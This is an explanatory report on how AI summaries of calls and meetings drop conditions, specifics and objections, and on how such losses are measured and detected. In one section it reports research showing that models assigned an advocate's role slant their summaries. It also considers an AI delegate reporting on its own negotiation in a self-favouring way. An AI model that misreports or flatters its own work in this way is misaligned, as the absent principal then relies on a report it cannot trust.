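Even if the transcript of the supply call is perfect, a language model has to cut it to a short report, as a human note-taker would, and the owner needs that report to keep the right details. *Findings of the Third Automatic Minuting (AutoMin) Challenge* (Shinde, Besacier and colleagues, 2025) describes project meetings whose transcripts average about 6,550 words and whose human-written minutes average about 430.

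### One pass or several

In the simplest method, the software gives the model the whole transcript with a short instruction, and the model writes the report in one step. An hour-long meeting comes to about 20,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read). Recent models can take that in at once, so they can connect a price at minute 8 with a remark about it at minute 35. But the model has to find the evidence, decide what matters and write the report all in that one step. Sonali, Varshney and Ekbal (2026), in *ReSUM*, argue that this is too much to do at once when a summary must answer a particular question. In their system, a planner directs separate agents that retrieve passages and summarise them. The system did consistently better on tests of such summaries. The shop owner could ask a system like this, "What conditions did anyone attach?", but would have to think of the question first.

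The older method cuts the transcript into pieces, summarises each one and merges the results. Suppose the software cuts the supply call into five pieces and writes 250 words on each. The merging step receives 1,250 words and must cut that by 80% to produce a 250-word report. If it works only from the five summaries, it can't restore anything they left out. *Segment-level Tree Search for Long Meeting Document Summarization* (2026) describes this build-up of errors in earlier systems. Its method writes several candidate summaries for each piece and searches for the best combination before joining them.

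Cutting a transcript into pieces also separates remarks that belong together. If the supplier quotes a price at minute 8 and adds at minute 35 that "that was for full pallets", the price and its condition end up in different pieces. The model that merges the summaries may well leave out the condition.

Kirstein, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Re-FRAME the Meeting Summarization SCOPE*, divide the work by task instead. Their model lists facts, each with the context a reader needs to understand it, and scores them for relevance from 1 to 10. It keeps about 40% of them, arranges these in an outline and writes the summary from that. The typical severity of omissions was 3 or 4 out of 5 when GPT-4o summarised in one pass, and 1 with the staged method. When the researchers put all the stages into one prompt, the severity rose to 4 again. A language model gave these scores, so they are weaker evidence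 than human ratings, but the difference is large enough to take seriously.

The staged method's instructions tell the model to discard fillers such as "Mm-hmm" and hedged statements such as "Maybe we should...". This removes a lot of clutter, but it is a weakness for delegation. On the supply call, "Mm-hmm" could be the supplier's only answer to a question, and a hedge could be the only sign that March is in doubt.

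### Where material gets lost

Models don't cover all parts of a conversation evenly when they summarise it. In *DIAL-SUMMER*, Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues (2026) had people check 192 summaries of written chats between a person and an AI assistant. The chats had only 4 to 20 turns, yet 30% of the summaries skipped at least one turn, most often from the middle. In *Spot the BlindSpots*, Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar (2025) found that models summarising real contact-centre calls gave too much space to the early parts. Neither pattern suits the owner, because people tend to state the problem early in a call and settle it in the middle or near the end.

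Brief remarks are also easy to lose in a summary. In the supply call, the search for an old invoice might take five minutes, while the condition "if the owner confirms" takes about two seconds. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues give "I don't consent" as an example of a short turn that can have legal force. Objections can be lost the same way, since people often state them briefly and then let the meeting move on.

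Other points are never stated in a single sentence. The supplier offers March delivery, the colleague doubts it, and twenty minutes later someone mentions that two drivers have left. Each remark looks minor on its own, so the model has to put the three together to report that the March delivery is at risk.

A summary with fixed headings can leave out whatever doesn't fit them. The staged method of Kirstein and colleagues labels every fact as a decision, an action item, an insight or context. It scores decisions 9 or 10 for relevance and supporting context 4 to 6. The colleague's objection to March is neither a decision nor an action item. If the model labels it as context, it ranks below the "decision" it calls into question. A heading for open points would give the objection a place, though the owner would spend a few seconds reading an empty heading when there were none.

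### Faithfulness and coverage

Two fractions describe the quality of a report:

faithfulness = statements in the report that the record supports / all statements in the report

coverage = important points that the report contains / all important points in the record

Suppose 12 points from the supply call matter to the owner, and a fuller version of the report contains nine statements. The record supports eight of them, and each covers a different point. The ninth, that everyone accepted March, is false. Faithfulness is 8/9, or 89%, and coverage is 8/12, or 67%.

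| Report | Faithfulness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Nine statements, one of them false | 8/9 = 89% | 8/12 = 67% |
| The same report without the false statement | 8/8 = 100% | 8/12 = 67% |
| One true statement: "The supplier offered delivery in March." | 1/1 = 100% | 1/12 = 8% |

Deleting the false statement makes the report fully faithful, but it can still mislead the owner. The four missing points might be the condition on 30-day payment, the objection to March, the better prices for larger orders and the supplier's request for an answer by Friday. The report correctly states that the delegate accepted 30-day payment and that the supplier offered March. An owner who reads this will think the deal is done and miss the Friday deadline.

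A stricter checker might reject "the delegate accepted 30-day payment" because it omits the condition attached to the acceptance, which is part of the meaning. A checker that treats the acceptance and the condition as separate facts would pass the statement and count the missing condition only against coverage. The faithfulness score therefore depends on how the checker splits sentences into statements.

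A report can also present a claim as fact. If the supplier says "we've never missed a delivery", the report may state that the supplier has never missed one. A checker that looks for the words in the transcript will find them, so it won't catch the error. Ramnath and colleagues found this kind of distortion in 21% of their summaries. They consider it acceptable when little is at stake but a problem in, say, a conversation between a bank and its client. It is also a problem for the owner, because a supplier has reasons to exaggerate.

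Another weakness of coverage is that it counts every point equally. If the four missing points are each three times as important as the other eight, the report covers 8 of 20 units of importance, or 40%. Only the owner can set those weights, but a summariser could use the mandate as a guide. Similarly, a second method from Kirstein and colleagues has the model answer nine questions about the reader's role, goals and knowledge before it selects facts. Five people typically ranked its summaries above those from two simpler tailoring methods.

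### Nine kinds of error

Kirstein, Ruas and Gipp (2024), in *What's Wrong?*, sorted the errors in meeting summaries into nine types. Human annotators then looked for each type in 200 summaries of academic, business and parliamentary meetings.

| Error | What it would look like on the supply call | Share of summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Total omission: a key topic is missing | Nothing about payment | 81% |
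| Partial omission: a topic lacks important detail | "30-day terms", without the condition | 79% |
| Hallucination: the summary contradicts the meeting or adds to it | "The supplier offered a discount" | 62% |
| Irrelevance: side matters take up space | A paragraph on the old invoice | 51% |
| Repetition: the same information comes up again | March delivery under three headings | 49% |
| Structure: events are in the wrong order | The objection comes before the offer | 47% |
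| Language: wording is wrong or ambiguous | "They will confirm", without saying who | 43% |
| Incoherence: sentences don't fit together | "March is settled, so the date is open" | 39% |
| Coreference: a statement belongs to someone else | "The supplier will confirm the 30 days" | 19% |

These shares are weak evidence about current products, because the summaries came from GPT-3.5, a small Microsoft model and three older systems. The researchers also chose the mix of 169 faulty summaries and 31 clean ones for comparison. The summaries averaged 117 words for meetings of about 9,070 words, so they were 78 times shorter than their source, while the owner's 250-word report is 27 times shorter than its source. Even an excellent writer would have to drop whole topics to summarize such a meeting in 117 words.

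### Scores that missed the errors

For years, researchers compared summarisers mainly with automatic scores. The best known, ROUGE, measures how many words or phrases a summary shares with one that a person wrote. Suppose the human version is "30-day terms if the owner confirms". The summary "30-day terms if the supplier confirms" shares five of the six words and scores 83%, although it names the wrong party. "Payment within a month, pending approval from the shop" is correct but scores 17%, because it shares only "the".

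Kirstein, Wahle and colleagues (2024), in *What's under the hood*, compared automatic summary scores with errors that people had marked. A useful score should fall when a summary contains an error, giving a correlation close to −1. For one older summariser, the single-word version of ROUGE fell somewhat when information was missing (−0.40) but had practically no correlation with hallucination (0.05). Two other scores, BLEU and QuestEval, tended to rise as hallucinations became more serious (0.35 and 0.34). In about a third of all pairings of a score with an error type, the score either did not respond to the error or rose with it.

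ROUGE's reaction to omissions didn't replicate either. In *Is my Meeting Summary Good?*, Kirstein, Ruas and Gipp (2024) used summaries from five systems instead of one, and ROUGE's correlation with omissions was 0.01. They built an evaluator from several GPT-4o calls, each with a narrow task. It did better, but its best correlation with the presence of omissions was only −0.30.

Using a language model as the judge doesn't always help. Shinde and colleagues report that in the 2023 round of the minute-taking challenge, GPT-4 agreed with people less than two-thirds of the time, and often barely more than half, on which of two systems was better. ROUGE did better. A high score on either kind of measure is therefore weak evidence that a vendor's reports keep what an absent principal needs.

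### How newer models compare

Newer models make few unsupported statements but still leave out a lot. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization*, tested 28 models on 1,800 conversations, including 300 meetings with about eight speakers each. The only instruction was "Summarize the above conversation". The study's "completeness" is the share of key facts a summary contains, which this report calls coverage.

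| Model, on meetings | Coverage | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62% | 98% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning version | 55% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 54% | 97% |

The meetings had about 20 key facts each, so GPT-5 left out roughly four and DeepSeek-R1 nine. GPT-5 left out fewer partly because it included more minor material. Only 64% of its sentences contained a key fact, against 74% for DeepSeek-R1. GPT-5's coverage was about 91% on both customer-service chats and medical consultations, which are much shorter and usually have only two speakers. A delegate's call with several people on the other side is probably more like the meetings.

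Summaries in the study averaged about 22 statements. If each statement has a 98.2% chance of being supported, which was GPT-5's faithfulness score for meetings, and errors are independent, about one in three summaries of that length contains at least one unsupported statement.

Engineers at Cisco saw a similar pattern when they tested three models for Webex, the company's meeting software. Their paper, *Evaluating AI Meeting Summaries with a Reusable Cross-Domain Pipeline* (Zhong, Wang and Zhang, 2026), found no significant difference in accuracy between GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 on 114 meetings, but the models differed in how much they kept. GPT-5.1 did best, with 0.94 out of 1 for coverage and 0.89 for completeness. Cisco's definitions differ from those of Zhou and colleagues, so the two sets of scores aren't comparable.

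Both studies may overstate how much the models' summaries keep. In each, language models drafted the list of what mattered, and people reviewed only part of it. If the drafting model missed the condition "if the owner confirms", a summary that left it out could still get full marks. However, all the models named here date from 2025, and the best current ones may keep more.

### Biases in 2,500 contact-centre calls

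Mayilvaghanan and colleagues at Observe.AI, a contact-centre software company, studied which kinds of material summaries favour. Their method, BlindSpot, compares the make-up of a call with that of its summary and doesn't need a list of important points. They applied it to 2,500 real calls, each summarised by 20 models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, Nova and DeepSeek families. The calls averaged 37 minutes, not much shorter than the supply call.

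GPT-4o first labels every turn of the call, for example by topic, politeness and urgency. Other labels, such as the turn's length and which fifth of the call it falls in, come from simple calculations. A model then splits the summary into single claims, which get the same kinds of labels, and links each claim to the turns it came from. A human annotator checked 1,000 pairs of turns and claims and agreed with about 94% of GPT-4o's labels.

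Two measures compare the labels. The first, the fidelity gap, is half the sum of the differences between each label's share of the call and its share of the summary:

fidelity gap = ½ × Σ |share in the call − share in the summary|

The first measure runs from 0 for identical shares to 1 for no overlap. The second is the percentage of the labels in the call that appear at least once in the summary. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues call this coverage, but it counts kinds of material rather than important points, so "kinds kept" is a clearer name.

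Suppose the supplier takes 50% of the turns on the supply call, the delegate 40% and the colleague 10%. In the report, 60% of the content comes from the supplier, 40% from the delegate and none from the colleague. The fidelity gap is only ½ × (0.1 + 0 + 0.1) = 0.1, even though the report keeps just two of the three speakers and leaves out the colleague, who was the person who objected.

BlindSpot has 15 categories of bias in five groups. These are the averages for all 20 models:

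| Group | Category | Fidelity gap | Kinds kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Names, dates, sums and other specifics | 0.39 | 54% |
| | Topic | 0.24 | 77% |
| | Solutions offered | 0.15 | 85% |
| | Repetition by either side | 0.35 | 62% |
| Structure | Position in the call | 0.16 | 98% |
| | Length of turn | 0.12 | 87% |
| | Order of events | 0.73 | not applicable |
| Speakers | Who is talking | 0.15 | 98% |
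| | What the agent does | 0.48 | 67% |
| Style | Complexity of language | 0.20 | 83% |
| | Hesitations and false starts | 0.18 | 69% |
| | Politeness | 0.22 | 95% |
| Feeling | Sentiment | 0.19 | 83% |
| | Shifts in emotion | 0.33 | not applicable |
| | Urgency | 0.14 | 93% |

The order of events has by far the largest gap. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues conclude that models often change the sequence, which can hide cause and effect. If the report puts the objection to March before the delegate's acceptance of 30 days, the owner may think the delegate gave way to calm a dispute. But the labels for this category include "omitted" and "added" as well as "shifted", so part of the gap may come from missing events rather than rearranged ones.

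The result for specific details matters most to someone who has to act on a report. When a call mentions six kinds of detail, such as a date, a price and an order number, the summary typically keeps about three. The real loss may be greater, because a summary that keeps one date out of five still gets full credit for dates. The models also under-represented directives, meaning concrete steps for someone to take, and over-represented negative sentiment. Contact-centre summaries tend to explain the problem better than the next step.

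Some of these figures are uncertain because a more detailed table in the paper's appendix gives very different ones. The results for specifics and repetition are the same in both places. For urgency, however, the appendix table shows summaries keeping 19% of the kinds rather than 93%, and for the agent's actions, 43% rather than 67%. It gives the gap for the order of events as 0.37 rather than 0.73. The loss of specifics is therefore better supported than the ranking of all 15 categories.

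Shorter summaries tended to be more biased, with a correlation of 0.72 between compression and the average gap across the 20 models. GPT-4o's overall quality scores barely reflected this. Amazon's Nova Pro received 4.85 out of 5, one of the best scores, although its summaries were 31 times shorter than the calls and kept slightly fewer kinds of material than average.

### What better instructions changed

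Mayilvaghanan and colleagues then wrote a long prompt to counter the biases they had found, instructing models to draw on the middle and end of the call, keep events in order, and include dates, sums, reference numbers and concrete steps. All nine models they tried it on kept more kinds of material, with gains of 1.5 to 5.9 percentage points. The fidelity gap shrank for eight of them, by at most 0.047.

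Claude Sonnet 4 improved the most, but its summaries became more than twice as long. GPT-4.1 gained 2.5 points with almost no change in length, so better instructions can improve summaries without making them much longer. The quality scores that GPT-4o assigned as judge fell for all nine models, perhaps because it rated shorter, more focused summaries higher. A developer who relied on those scores would have rejected the new prompt.

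One of the paper's examples shows what such a prompt can miss. A customer complains about a leaking product with mismatched parts. Nova Pro's first summary mentions that the customer won't pay for a second unit until someone resolves the problem. The "improved" summary is longer and adds that the agent promised to schedule a pickup, which a manager would want to know, but it omits the second unit and the customer's condition for paying for it.

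## What happens to disagreement in a summary

Reporting a disagreement means stating at least two positions and who holds them, so a summariser that is short of space can save words by reporting only one. The summary then covers the subject but omits the dispute.

Suppose that on the supply call, the supplier offers delivery in March, and the colleague answers, "We can't do March, not with two drivers gone." The supplier says, "We'll probably manage," and the delegate moves on to payment. The objection could disappear from the report to the owner in four ways.

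| What happens to the objection | Line in the report | What the owner believes |
|---|---|---|
| The report leaves it out | "The supplier offered delivery in March." | Nobody objected |
| The report merges the two views | "The supplier's team expects to deliver in March, though timing is tight." | The team agrees on a cautious yes |
| The report treats a tentative answer as settled | "Delivery will be in March." | The date is fixed |
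| The report keeps the objection but not the objector or the force | "Some concern was raised about timing." | Somebody had a minor worry |

### Four ways to lose an objection

The line that leaves out the objection is true, so a check for unsupported statements would pass it.

The merged line may mislead the owner more, even though it looks more careful. It combines a firm no and a weak yes into a cautious yes, which nobody on the call expressed. The owner might respond to "timing is tight" by allowing an extra week, when the colleague meant that delivery in March was impossible.

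A summary that treats open points as settled might turn "We'll probably manage" into "delivery will be in March" and drop "if the owner confirms" from the payment terms. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) studies checklists for language models that grade summaries. One question on its checklist is whether tentative plans and open issues stay open, and another is whether the summary keeps negations, conditions and exceptions. One revision added checks for related errors, such as reporting a superseded version as final or a joke as someone's real position. After that revision, the share of consistent summaries that passed fell from 78.4% to 54.9%, so the checklist wrongly rejected almost half of them.

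Speakers often signal doubt with small words, which summaries tend to remove. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (Wake, Tsugawa and Amagasa, 2026) compared the transcripts of 74 long Japanese medical videos with their summaries. Conversational hedges such as "maybe" and "I feel that" were rarer in the summaries. Words of certainty were rarer too, so the summaries did not simply sound more confident.

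Another model then judged whether each video was misinformation. It mistook 32 of the 64 false videos for sound ones when it read summaries, but only one when it read full transcripts. This comparison probably overstates the harm from summarizing, because with full transcripts the model called nearly every video false, including six of the ten sound ones. The summaries also came from a small, older model.

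A participant's web page, *Summaries vs. Transcripts*, reports that AI summaries of a committee's meetings at Intersect, a membership organisation for the Cardano blockchain, recorded proposals as decisions. According to the page, one member called a plan "just really my proposal", but the summary said the committee had agreed to it. At another meeting, members stated that they had no quorum, yet the summary listed several decisions. This is one participant's account, and its numbers are too unreliable to show how often the error happens. The page claims to cover 14 meetings but describes only eight, and its headline rates of 89% and 73% don't match any whole number of meetings out of 14.

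An owner who reads "Some concern was raised about timing" at least learns there was a problem. But the passive verb leaves out who spoke, and "some concern" could mean anything from a passing doubt to a refusal. If the concern came from a colleague who runs the warehouse, the owner should ring the warehouse. An owner who assumes the delegate raised it may also assume the supplier dealt with it.

Common automatic scores barely drop when a summary attributes views to the wrong people. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (Cunningham, Cross and Greene, 2025) shows this with an invented debate about office spending, in which John wants to spend more on doughnuts, Paul calls it a waste of money, and Ringo prefers pastries. BERTScore, which compares the meaning of the words in two texts, gave 0.79 to a faithful summary, 0.72 to one that swapped John's and Paul's opinions, and only 0.62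 to a correct paraphrase.

Dissent is easier to preserve in a summary when people vote formally. *Participation and Representation in Local Government Speech* (2026) compared a language model with a human coder on city council meetings. When the model detected an issue, its vote counts were highly accurate, and the only two mismatches came from confusion over the order of the yes, no and abstain columns. A supply call has no votes, so the report has to convey the strength of an objection in words.

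### Minority views in 1,000 written opinions

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested whether summaries represent people with minority views as well as they represent everyone else. The researchers collected 1,000 written opinions from people in the United States on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI had changed their lives. They also asked whether each person thought their opinion differed from that of most Americans. They counted only those who answered "yes" as the minority, leaving out anyone who answered "no" or "I'm not sure".

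Each model summarised the 1,000 opinions on a question. A scoring model, trained on human ratings, then estimated from 0 to 1 how well the summary represented each person's opinion. Every model represented the minority less well, by as much as 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. In the study's main test, the best and worst of 18 models differed by only 0.05 to 0.1 on similar measures. Holding a minority view on tariffs could therefore reduce how well a summary represented someone by about as much as switching from one of the best models to one of the weakest.

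The researchers also defined minorities without asking anyone, by converting each opinion into numbers that represent its meaning and picking out the roughly 10% that differed most from the opinions closest to them. For tariffs, they did this separately among supporters, opponents and neutral respondents, so they found people with unusual reasons rather than an unpopular position. One person, for example, favoured tariffs because they restart conversations about race. Most models represented these opinions less well too, with average gaps of 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. Randomly chosen groups of the same size showed a gap of only 0.001 to 0.002, so group size doesn't explain the result.

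Fewer than one in ten of the people in either minority group belonged to both. People who felt they were in a minority often held fairly common views but expressed them hesitantly, and the researchers think this made their opinions easier to overlook. On a call, an objection can be both unusual and hesitant. However, the scoring model's scores correlated only moderately with human ratings (about 0.48), and a vague opinion may score low simply because it contains little for a summary to match.

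These results come from written opinions by people who never heard one another. A summary of 1,000 opinions has to drop nearly all individual remarks, whereas a report on a three-person call has room for everybody's position. But an objection on a call may be half a sentence that makes sense only after the previous speaker's turn, and speech recognition may have garbled it before the summary is written. The tendency to under-represent unusual views plausibly carries over to speech, but the size of the gap doesn't.

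Cunningham and colleagues studied real debates, which are closer to a live conversation. They had five models summarise 50 debates from the European Parliament, about 25 speeches each. To measure how much of each speaker's position survived, they had another model try to reconstruct it from the summary alone, then compared the result with the original speech. When models summarised a debate in one pass, speakers in the middle of the debate were generally represented worst. The two smallest models left many of them out completely, while GPT-5 had the weakest bias. Speakers of languages with less material online were also represented less well, even when the models worked from official English translations.

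Telling the models to give equal attention to all speakers had no significant effect on this bias. It helped more to summarise each speech separately, listing its issue, position, argument and proposal, before combining the results. But parliamentary speeches are clearly separated and have named speakers. On the supply call, a system would first have to recognise that the colleague's one sentence is a separate position.

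### Merging positions before writing

Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*, work out what a group thinks before a language model writes anything. They tested the method on film reviews, with an average of 94 short reviews per film. It has five steps:

1. A language model reads each review and scores the critic's view of up to seven aspects, such as plot, script and pacing, from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive).
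2. The program lists every possible overall verdict, in which each aspect is either good or bad. Seven aspects give 2⁷ = 128 verdicts.
3. It measures how far each verdict is from each critic. If a critic gives an aspect the score *c*, the distance is 1 − *c* when the verdict calls that aspect good and *c* when it calls it bad. Aspects that the critic didn't mention don't count.
4. It adds up the distances and chooses the verdict with the smallest total. If several verdicts tie, it averages them.
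5. A language model turns the result for each aspect into a sentence, then combines the sentences into a summary.

On the supply call, one aspect might be whether the supplier can deliver in March. Suppose the model scores the supplier's "We'll probably manage" at 0.7 and the colleague's refusal at 0. The total distance from these two scores is 0.3 + 1 = 1.3 for a yes (1) and 0.7 + 0 = 0.7 for a no (0). The method chooses no because its total is smaller, and the summary leaves out the supplier's offer.

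If the delegate had added "March suits us" and the model had scored that as 1, the total would stay at 1.3 for a yes but rise to 1.7 for a no. The method would then choose yes, and the colleague's objection would disappear instead. The delegate's remark would have changed the result, although it contains no information about whether the supplier has enough drivers.

Any aspect works this way, because the total distance for "good" is smaller exactly when the average score is above one half. If 60 critics give a script 1 and 40 give it 0, the merged verdict is that the script is good, with no sign that 40 critics disagreed. When the scores are all 0 or 1, the method amounts to a majority vote on each aspect, although Aghaebe and colleagues present it as an alternative to majority voting. Only an exact tie produces a value in between, and the prompt for the writing model, given in their appendix,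 allows for only 0 or 1.

Even so, the method helped small models. GPT-4.1 graded how clearly the summaries expressed disagreement, on a scale up to 10. Using the method instead of having the model combine the reviews as it wrote raised the grade from 1.18 to 6.42 for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and from 3.25 to 6.79 for one with 8 billion. In one example, both Llama models had produced programming instructions instead of a summary when they worked directly from the reviews, so part of the improvement came from completing the task at all. The method lowered GPT-5's grade from 6.66 to 5.13. A summary that praises the acting and criticises the plot may also be graded as expressing disagreement, even if it gives only the majority view of each.

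For an absent principal, the positions are most useful before the program merges them:

| Point | Supplier | Colleague | Delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery in March | Probably | No, because two drivers have left | Did not respond |
| Payment in 30 days | Proposed it | No view | Yes, if the owner confirms |

This table is short enough to put in the report unchanged, and it preserves both the objection and the condition. Like any merged verdict, it depends on the model identifying each position correctly.

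### Asking for the conflict

A simpler approach is to tell the model to keep the disagreement. *The Rashomon Wikipedia* (Creanga, Dinu and Dinu, 2026) tested this on the Romanian and Turkish Wikipedia articles about a night attack against an Ottoman army in 1462. A model extracted claims from both articles and matched the ones that conflicted, such as whether the attack was a victory or a failed assassination. The paper compared four prompts for summarising them, and a separate language model run scored the results from 0 to 1.

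| Instruction | Neutrality | Conflict preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise the sources | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Write a diplomatic report acceptable to both sides | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Write as a peer-reviewed historian | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Preserve the conflict and attribute each claim | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The model often chose one side's version when given the plain instruction, but preserved the conflict completely with the other three. Giving it a role in which people usually report both sides was enough, without an explicit order not to resolve the dispute.

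This evidence is encouraging but limited, since it covers one historical event. An earlier step had also already found the conflicting claims for the model. Finding them is probably harder on a call, where the colleague may contradict the supplier without using the word "March". This difficulty may partly explain why the instruction to give equal attention failed in the parliamentary debates. The models there had to find each position among about 25 speeches, and nobody had told them to report who disagreed with whom.

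For the supply call, an owner could write: "For every point on which people differed, state who took which position, and do not resolve it." This is easy to try, but the model may present a passing joke as a dispute. Creanga and colleagues also warn about false balance, where a baseless claim gets the same standing as a sound one. The owner may still prefer reading about a few unnecessary disputes to missing a real one, because they can dismiss the unnecessary ones in seconds.

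### A report written for one side

The delegate that represented the owner on a call may also write the report of it, which is a further source of bias. *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law* (Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer, 2025) studied how a role changes a summary. OpenAI's o1 and Llama 3.3 summarised 200 judgments of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, once without a role and otherwise as a judge, a prosecutor or a lawyer for one of the parties. Other models listed the facts in each judgment and checked which ones each summary contained.

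The summaries for the parties' lawyers contained fewer of the facts than those written in the role of a judge or without a role. Length doesn't explain this, since o1's summaries for defence lawyers in criminal cases averaged 670 words, while those without a role averaged 337. The instructions explain some of it, because they asked for arguments that supported the client and then for facts to back them up. They also asked the model to anticipate and refute counterarguments, but the summaries still contained fewer of the facts.

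It is less clear that the selection of facts favoured the client. Defence summaries included favourable facts 1 to 4 percentage points more often than unfavourable ones, but the difference was about 5 points in summaries written without a role. Three people with Swiss legal training saw a much stronger slant. In criminal cases, they judged all of o1's defence summaries favourable to the defence, but fewer than 20% of its prosecution summaries. They rated only ten cases, half of them criminal, and their agreement was moderate at best. Still, a slant can also come from wording and order, which a count of facts would miss.

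A delegate with the mandate "secure 30-day terms and delivery in March" has a role similar to that of a lawyer writing a brief. Without meaning to conceal anything, it might open its report with what it achieved and treat the colleague's objection as a counterargument that the supplier answered. In court, a one-sided brief does limited harm because the other side files its own, but the owner receives only one report.

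One remedy is to have a separate model, with no stake in the negotiation, write the report from the transcript. It would need the mandate to know which subjects matter to the owner, but its instructions should be to report what happened on each one rather than how well the delegate did. Cho and colleagues suggest showing readers what the summary for each role leaves out. On the supply call, a second summary written for the supplier would probably put "the owner has yet to confirm the payment terms" near the top, because the supplier is waiting for that answer.

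### What silence in a report is worth

A report that mentions no dispute doesn't guarantee that there wasn't one. Suppose 30% of calls have a dispute and reports omit half of these. Out of 100 calls, the owner receives 85 reports that mention no dispute, 70 from calls without one and 15 from calls where it was omitted. The chance that such a report omits a dispute is therefore 15/85, or 17.6%.

Before reading the report, the owner would have put the chance at 30%, so the silence removes less than half of the risk. If reports omit only 18% of contested moments, the chance falls to 0.054/0.754, or 7.2%. In general, if *p* is the share of calls with a contested moment and *m* is the share of these that reports omit:

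chance of a hidden contested moment = *pm* / (1 − *p* + *pm*)

| Calls with a contested moment | Reports omit 18% | Reports omit 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.0% | 5.3% |
| 30% | 7.2% | 17.6% |
| 60% | 21.3% | 42.9% |

The shares of contested calls are invented. The omission rates are close to those of GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, which left 19% and 46% of key facts out of meeting summaries, but nobody has shown that models omit objections as often as other facts.

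The calculation also assumes that a call has at most one contested moment, that all contested moments are equally likely to be left out of a report, that reports never invent disputes, and that the owner notices every dispute a report mentions. The second assumption is the least realistic, because a report is probably more likely to include a flat refusal than a muttered doubt. A report that mentions no dispute is therefore better evidence that nobody flatly refused than that nobody muttered a doubt.

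When a report mentions no disagreement, the chance that there was one depends as much on the type of call as on the quality of the report. The chance is low for a call about moving a delivery by an hour, because few people argue about that. After a contract negotiation, where 60% of calls might have a dispute, the chance could still be more than 40%. If the owner has time to check only some of the transcripts, they should choose calls where they would have expected an argument but the report doesn't mention one.

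A report that mentions one dispute can also mislead the owner into thinking there were no others. If a call has two disputes and the report has an independent 50% chance of omitting each, half of such reports will mention exactly one. An owner who reads only about an argument over payment may wrongly conclude that delivery was not disputed.

If a summary reports no objections, requiring a line such as "Nobody objected to the delivery date" would help the principal tell whether there were none or the summary left them out, provided the system searches the transcript before writing the line. If the system missed an objection, the line would be false, and a check against the transcript could catch the error.

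### When minutes should leave disputes out

People who write minutes often leave disputes out on purpose, partly to keep the minutes short. After a board has argued for an hour and approved a budget, most readers need only the budget. They also do it to encourage candour, since people may be more willing to test an idea or change their minds if the minutes won't quote them.

Minutes can also become evidence. ABA Journal's *Use humans, not AI, to take meeting notes, attorneys say* reports lawyers' warnings that an AI's notes could be turned over in discovery, the process in which the sides in a lawsuit obtain evidence from each other. Sharing the notes could forfeit the confidentiality of legal advice. AI tools transcribe jokes, mistakes and offhand comments that a person would leave out. The lawyer Doug Raymond wants minutes to be accurate but also to have "the emphasis that the board would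 like".

Courts have taken different views of AI-created material. In February 2026 a federal court in New York ruled that privilege didn't cover AI-created documents that an executive had sent to a lawyer. Federal courts in Detroit and Colorado protected AI material belonging to people who represented themselves.

These are good reasons for a board whose members attended the meeting, because they remember the argument and only need the minutes to record its result. The shop owner didn't hear the argument about March, and it has no result yet. An absent owner should also distrust the emphasis that a board would like, because a delegate's report is partly about the delegate's own performance.

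Leaving out the colleague's objection to save space makes little sense, since "The colleague ruled out March because two drivers left" is only nine words. The colleague's candour is a stronger reason to keep it out of shared minutes, because they contradicted the supplier on a call with a customer and could get into trouble if the supplier read about it. The objection fits better in the owner's private report, with the colleague's role if possible, because a warehouse manager's doubt about delivery deserves more weight than a salesperson's.

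The legal argument depends on what the system stores. If it keeps the transcript, a court may obtain the objection from there, so leaving the objection out of the report hides it mainly from the owner. If it deletes the transcript, the report may be the only place the owner can find the objection. In a later dispute, a note that the owner knew about the missing drivers could hurt the owner's case, and a lawyer may reasonably advise against writing it down. But the owner then has to learn about the drivers another way before deciding whether to rely on March.

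The AI can safely leave some disputes out of the owner's report. If the colleague had checked the schedule during the call, found a replacement driver and agreed to March, the owner would lose little by reading only the date. The same goes for an argument between the supplier's staff about whose turn it was to send the invoice. The objection to March belongs in the report because it was unresolved when the call ended, and only the owner can decide whether to order the spring stock from someone else.

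## Detecting omissions

Omissions are harder to detect than false statements because they give the checker no words to search for. If the report to the shop owner falsely says "delivery in March", a search of the transcript for "March" leads to the colleague's refusal. If the report leaves out the better prices for larger orders, the checker has to go through the whole call and decide for each remark whether the owner needed it. Checking the statements in a nine-statement report takes nine lookups, but checking for omissions from a 45-minute call means reading about 450 turns.

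*Towards Understanding Omission in Dialogue Summarization* (Zou, Song and colleagues, 2022) defines a task in which software compares a conversation with its summary and finds the turns whose content the summary should have included, using a human-written summary as the standard. Omissions occurred throughout the conversations, so a detector couldn't concentrate on the beginning or the end. The best detectors scored around 50% on F1, a measure that combines the share of flagged turns that were real omissions with the share of real omissions flagged. On extracts from meetings, where only about 8% of turns were omissions, the best score was 41%. Detectors also did worse on summaries from better models, whose remaining omissions were harder to spot.

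### Notes with one fact removed

The usual check today is a second language model, called a judge, which reads the transcript and the summary and flags problems. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested such judges on notes of medical consultations, nearly all acted or scripted.

The researchers needed notes with exactly one known omission, so they listed the facts in each transcript, repaired the note until it contained them, and made a copy with one fact removed. This gave 298 pairs, and in another 202 pairs the copy had an added or altered fact. Clinicians' own notes were unsuitable because all 98 that the researchers audited differed from their transcripts in some way that mattered. About a third of the facts appeared in more than one place, which made them hard to remove completely. In 44% of attempts the result failed a check, mostly because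 the fact was still there or the note no longer read naturally.

The main measure is how often a judge rates the faulty note below its complete twin:

paired score = share of pairs with the faulty note rated lower + ½ × share of ties

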